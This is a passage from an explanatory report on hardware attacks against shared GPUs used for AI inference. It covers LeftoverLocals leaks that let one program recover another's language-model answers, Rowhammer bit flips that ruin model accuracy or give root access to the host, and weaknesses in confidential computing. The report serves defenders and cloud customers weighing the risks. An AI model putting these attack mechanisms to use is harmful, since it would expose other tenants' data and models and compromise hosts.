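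Shi and colleagues exclude side channels from GIFT's protection, so operators cannot rely on it to stop timing attacks. But GIFT's rule against combining two users' data seems to prevent one user from reusing another's cached text, which would remove the signal that PromptPeek depends on. The rule would also remove the savings from a shared cache, and the published overhead does not appear to include that loss.

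## Shared GPUs: leftover data and induced memory errors

Customers can also share a GPU while each runs a separate program and model. Researchers have found two ways for one program to harm another. On some GPUs, a program could read data that the previous program had left in a small memory. On others, an attacker could change data in memory that their own program had no permission to access.

### Three ways to share a GPU

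The simplest way to share a GPU is time-slicing, in which jobs take turns. Common scheduling tools give each job 250 milliseconds at a time by default, according to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). A job's data can stay in the GPU's main memory during another job's turn, because copying gigabytes out and back at every switch would waste much of the GPU's time.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) instead runs programs at the same time, which helps when no single program can keep the whole GPU busy. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets the operator divide one GPU into partitions, each with its own share of the processor and memory.

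| Mode | What the jobs have in common | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The processor, caches and memory chips | Page tables and the order of turns |
| MPS | The caches and memory chips, at the same moment | Page tables |
| MIG | The physical chip, its driver and its link to the host | Separate processor cores and memory channels |

A GPU uses page tables to translate each program's addresses into locations in the GPU's memory. A program normally cannot reach a location that is not listed in its own page tables.

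### LeftoverLocals

Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast local memory, usually 16 to 64 kilobytes, where programs keep data they are about to reuse. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) reported in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs did not clear this memory when one program finished and another began. This flaw, CVE-2023-4969, let the next program copy the leftover data without special privileges.

The researchers tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google also found it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their GPUs were unaffected, and the researchers saw no leak on Intel's.

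Local memory is small, but a language model refills it for every layer. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attacker could collect about 5.5 megabytes at a time. The test model had 33 layers, so one query leaked about 181 megabytes. This was enough data to identify which public model the victim was using. The attacker could then download that model and work out each token of the answer from the leaked input to the last layer.

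The researchers recovered the answers nearly word for word, though they gave no accuracy rate. Some tokens were missing or repeated, and others were replaced by similar ones, such as the name of a different technology company. The researchers had rewritten one calculation in the victim's software, llama.cpp, to use local memory in a more typical way. They believed a more complex attack would work without this change, but did not demonstrate one.

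The fixes were still incomplete on 1 February 2024. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked data when the researchers retested it in January. Qualcomm had an update for some devices, Imagination had released a fix in December 2023, and AMD was still investigating.

One driver for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory, but it used a separate GPU program to do so, and an attacker's program could run before it. To prevent this, the GPU has to finish a job and clear its memory as one uninterrupted step. Sorensen and Khlaaf expected this to slow programs somewhat but did not measure it. NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs seem to clear local memory already, which suggests that the slowdown is acceptable.

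### How repeated access flips bits

Clearing memory between jobs does not protect data that is still in use. A GPU's main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds or so.

A memory chip has to activate a whole row to read from it, and this slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a program activates one row many thousands of times before the next refresh, a nearby cell may lose enough charge to flip the bit it stores. This effect is called Rowhammer, and researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

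Page tables do not prevent induced memory errors, because the attacker reads only their own rows. The errors occur in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another customer. Many memory chips try to detect frequently accessed rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that evade this defence.

### GPUHammer: one flipped bit in a model

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar produced the first such bit flips on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and cloud providers also offer it. The researchers found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested.

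The researchers tried four of the bit flips on five image-recognition models. Two of the flips each reduced every model's accuracy to about 0.1% or less. One model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.02%.

A single bit can do this because a 16-bit floating-point number includes an exponent, a power of two that sets its size. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and overwhelms the rest of the calculation. The other two flips landed in less important bits and hardly affected accuracy. None of the eight flips could cause such damage in models with 32-bit weights.

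The attack worked only if the attacker and victim time-shared the GPU, error-correcting memory was off, and the victim's software used a memory manager that immediately reused space the attacker had just released. Tests on an A100 server GPU and an RTX 3080 laptop GPU produced no bit flips.

### The attacks of 2026: control of the host

Page tables are stored in the same GPU memory as everything else, so an attacker can try to flip bits in them. If a flip makes one of the attacker's own addresses point to a page table, the attacker can rewrite the table and reach any part of the GPU's memory.

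Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used this on a time-shared A6000 to steal another program's encryption keys and a language model's weights. They also altered one instruction in a widely used NVIDIA library, which cut models' accuracy, in the worst case to zero, without changing their weights. Finally, they corrupted data that the GPU driver trusted and gained root access to the host. This worked even when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which host memory a device can reach, was on.

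Two other teams published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that work only with the IOMMU disabled. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that GeForge also produced 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card.

All these attacks failed if the operator turned on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the wrong bit and report the data as correct. Earlier attacks produced so few flips that two were rarely close together.

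*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 150 times as many bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 as GDDRHammer, and about 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Most serious result | Protection that had to be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined model accuracy | ECC |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | ECC |
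| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host | None, in the strongest version |

With ECC enabled on the A6000, the GPUThor team caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, about one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until it was reset. The researchers estimate that an attacker could keep a machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day, assuming the cloud provider needs 18 minutes to restore it each time.

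The attack also caused one silent three-bit error, which gave the attacker root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Some of the detected errors could also give root access, but only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU shut down about 10 milliseconds later. The attacker needed around four days to find suitable errors and then less than two minutes to take over the host.

The paper demonstrates the takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that it worked on all four cards the team studied. The researchers rented the other three, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, from a provider that gave them no way to turn ECC on. The A5000 would probably be an easier target than the A6000, since it had more than three times as many flips per gigabyte with ECC off.

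GPUThor caused no bit flips on several other GPUs, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30 used in servers. Those cards may have better defences, or the attack may need a different access pattern to work on them. Large AI services mostly use server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and none of these teams has flipped bits in HBM on a GPU. However, laboratory tests have flipped bits in HBM2 chips outside a GPU, so HBM isn't inherently immune.

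### Error correction and monitoring

ECC is still worth using because it stops the weaker attacks and turns most of GPUThor's multiple flips into visible crashes. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. GPUBreach reports that two providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

In July 2025 NVIDIA told customers that ECC mitigated the problem, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a group that coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA now advises operators to combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem, and the problem has no CVE for a scanner to report.

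A sudden rise in corrected errors is a useful warning of an attack in progress. But GPUThor found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the card's record of retired memory rows does not include silent errors. Operators may also mistake the attack for failing hardware. After 18 hours of the attack, the A6000 marked itself as eligible for replacement under warranty.

### Partitions and whole GPUs

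MIG gives each tenant separate memory channels, so one tenant's rows are never next to another's. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar conclude that this would block their attack on a neighbour's model, though they did not test this. MIG is mainly available on server GPUs with HBM, so operators cannot rely on it to protect the workstation cards that are known to be vulnerable.

Partitions may still leak information through shared circuits. The GPUThor paper cites work by Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) that challenges MIG's isolation by studying the GPU's cache of recent address translations.

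GPUThor recommends that operators not share a physical GPU between tenants. If a clinic whose model needs 10 gigabytes rents a whole 80-gigabyte GPU, it pays for 70 gigabytes it does not use, but no other customer's memory rows are next to its own.

GPUBreach and GPUThor can both attack the host from a GPU with only one user, so giving each user a whole GPU does not protect the host. As with the container escapes, a virtual machine with its own GPU and driver would probably contain the attacker, provided that the IOMMU limits the GPU to that machine's memory.

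*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing leak between separate GPUs that share a host's memory. A customer worried about such leaks needs a dedicated host.

### Confidential computing

The defences so far assume that the customer trusts the cloud provider. Confidential computing, which GIFT-CC uses, is meant to protect data from the provider's software and staff as well. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host never receives. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA extends this protection to the GPU by encrypting the connection between the processor and the GPU. Its newer Blackwell models also encrypt the connections between GPUs.

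The customer can also check what is running, through a process called attestation. Suppose a clinic wants to send patient notes to a rented GPU:

1. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
2. The GPU produces a signed report about its own state.
3. The clinic's software checks both signatures and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.
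4. If they match, the clinic sends the notes over an encrypted connection.

A confidential virtual machine normally has one or more whole GPUs to itself, so other tenants' data is not in the neighbouring memory rows.

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell does and the Hopper generation does not. *CloakLM* (2026) states that both generations only control access to the memory and leave model weights there in readable form. The difference matters little against another tenant, whose software the access controls should block either way, but it could matter against someone with laboratory equipment and physical access to the GPU.

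The slowdown depends on the workload. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) summarises earlier tests on Hopper GPUs, in which inference that was mostly calculation ran at close to normal speed. Jobs that moved a lot of data between the CPU and GPU slowed down more, because the data has to be encrypted on the way.

Attestation is also incomplete on large Blackwell machines, where several confidential tenants can share the switches that connect their GPUs. A tenant can verify the GPUs, but not yet the software that manages the switches or the routes it has set up.

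### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. By watching the encrypted traffic, the researchers could work out secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports.

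With a stolen signing key, a dishonest host can pass the clinic's checks while running the clinic's job unprotected. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying this also defeats NVIDIA's confidential computing, although they did not attack the GPU itself. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used a device on the memory connection but worked only on older DDR4 memory. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail works on DDR5 and so affects current servers.

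The attacker must be able to open the server and control its operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Another tenant might take over the kernel with an attack such as GPUBreach or GPUThor, but could not open the server. A data-centre technician or a dishonest provider, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out, might do both. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Customers therefore still have to trust the provider's physical security, which attestation cannot verify.

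### What cloud customers actually share

All the attacks in this section are laboratory demonstrations on machines the researchers owned or rented. Sims notes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported a real Rowhammer attack. Both kinds of attack would be easy to miss, because reading leftover local memory leaves no log entry and a silent bit flip causes no crash. The risk may also have grown since 15 November 2026, when the GPUThor team planned to release its code.

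Sorensen and Khlaaf thought in 2024 that large providers such as AWS and Azure were unlikely to put two customers on one GPU without partitioning it, but they could not confirm this. The Next Web describes time-sharing as common in cloud AI services but gives no figures. Both could be right, because a company can rent a whole GPU from a large provider and then time-slice it among its own customers. Google's Kubernetes service, for instance, supports time-slicing.

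Tenants of smaller providers and university clusters that time-slice workstation cards are probably the most exposed. A customer usually cannot tell from inside a container whether anyone else is using the GPU, but can ask the provider whether it is dedicated, partitioned or time-sliced, what type of memory it has, and whether ECC and the IOMMU are on.
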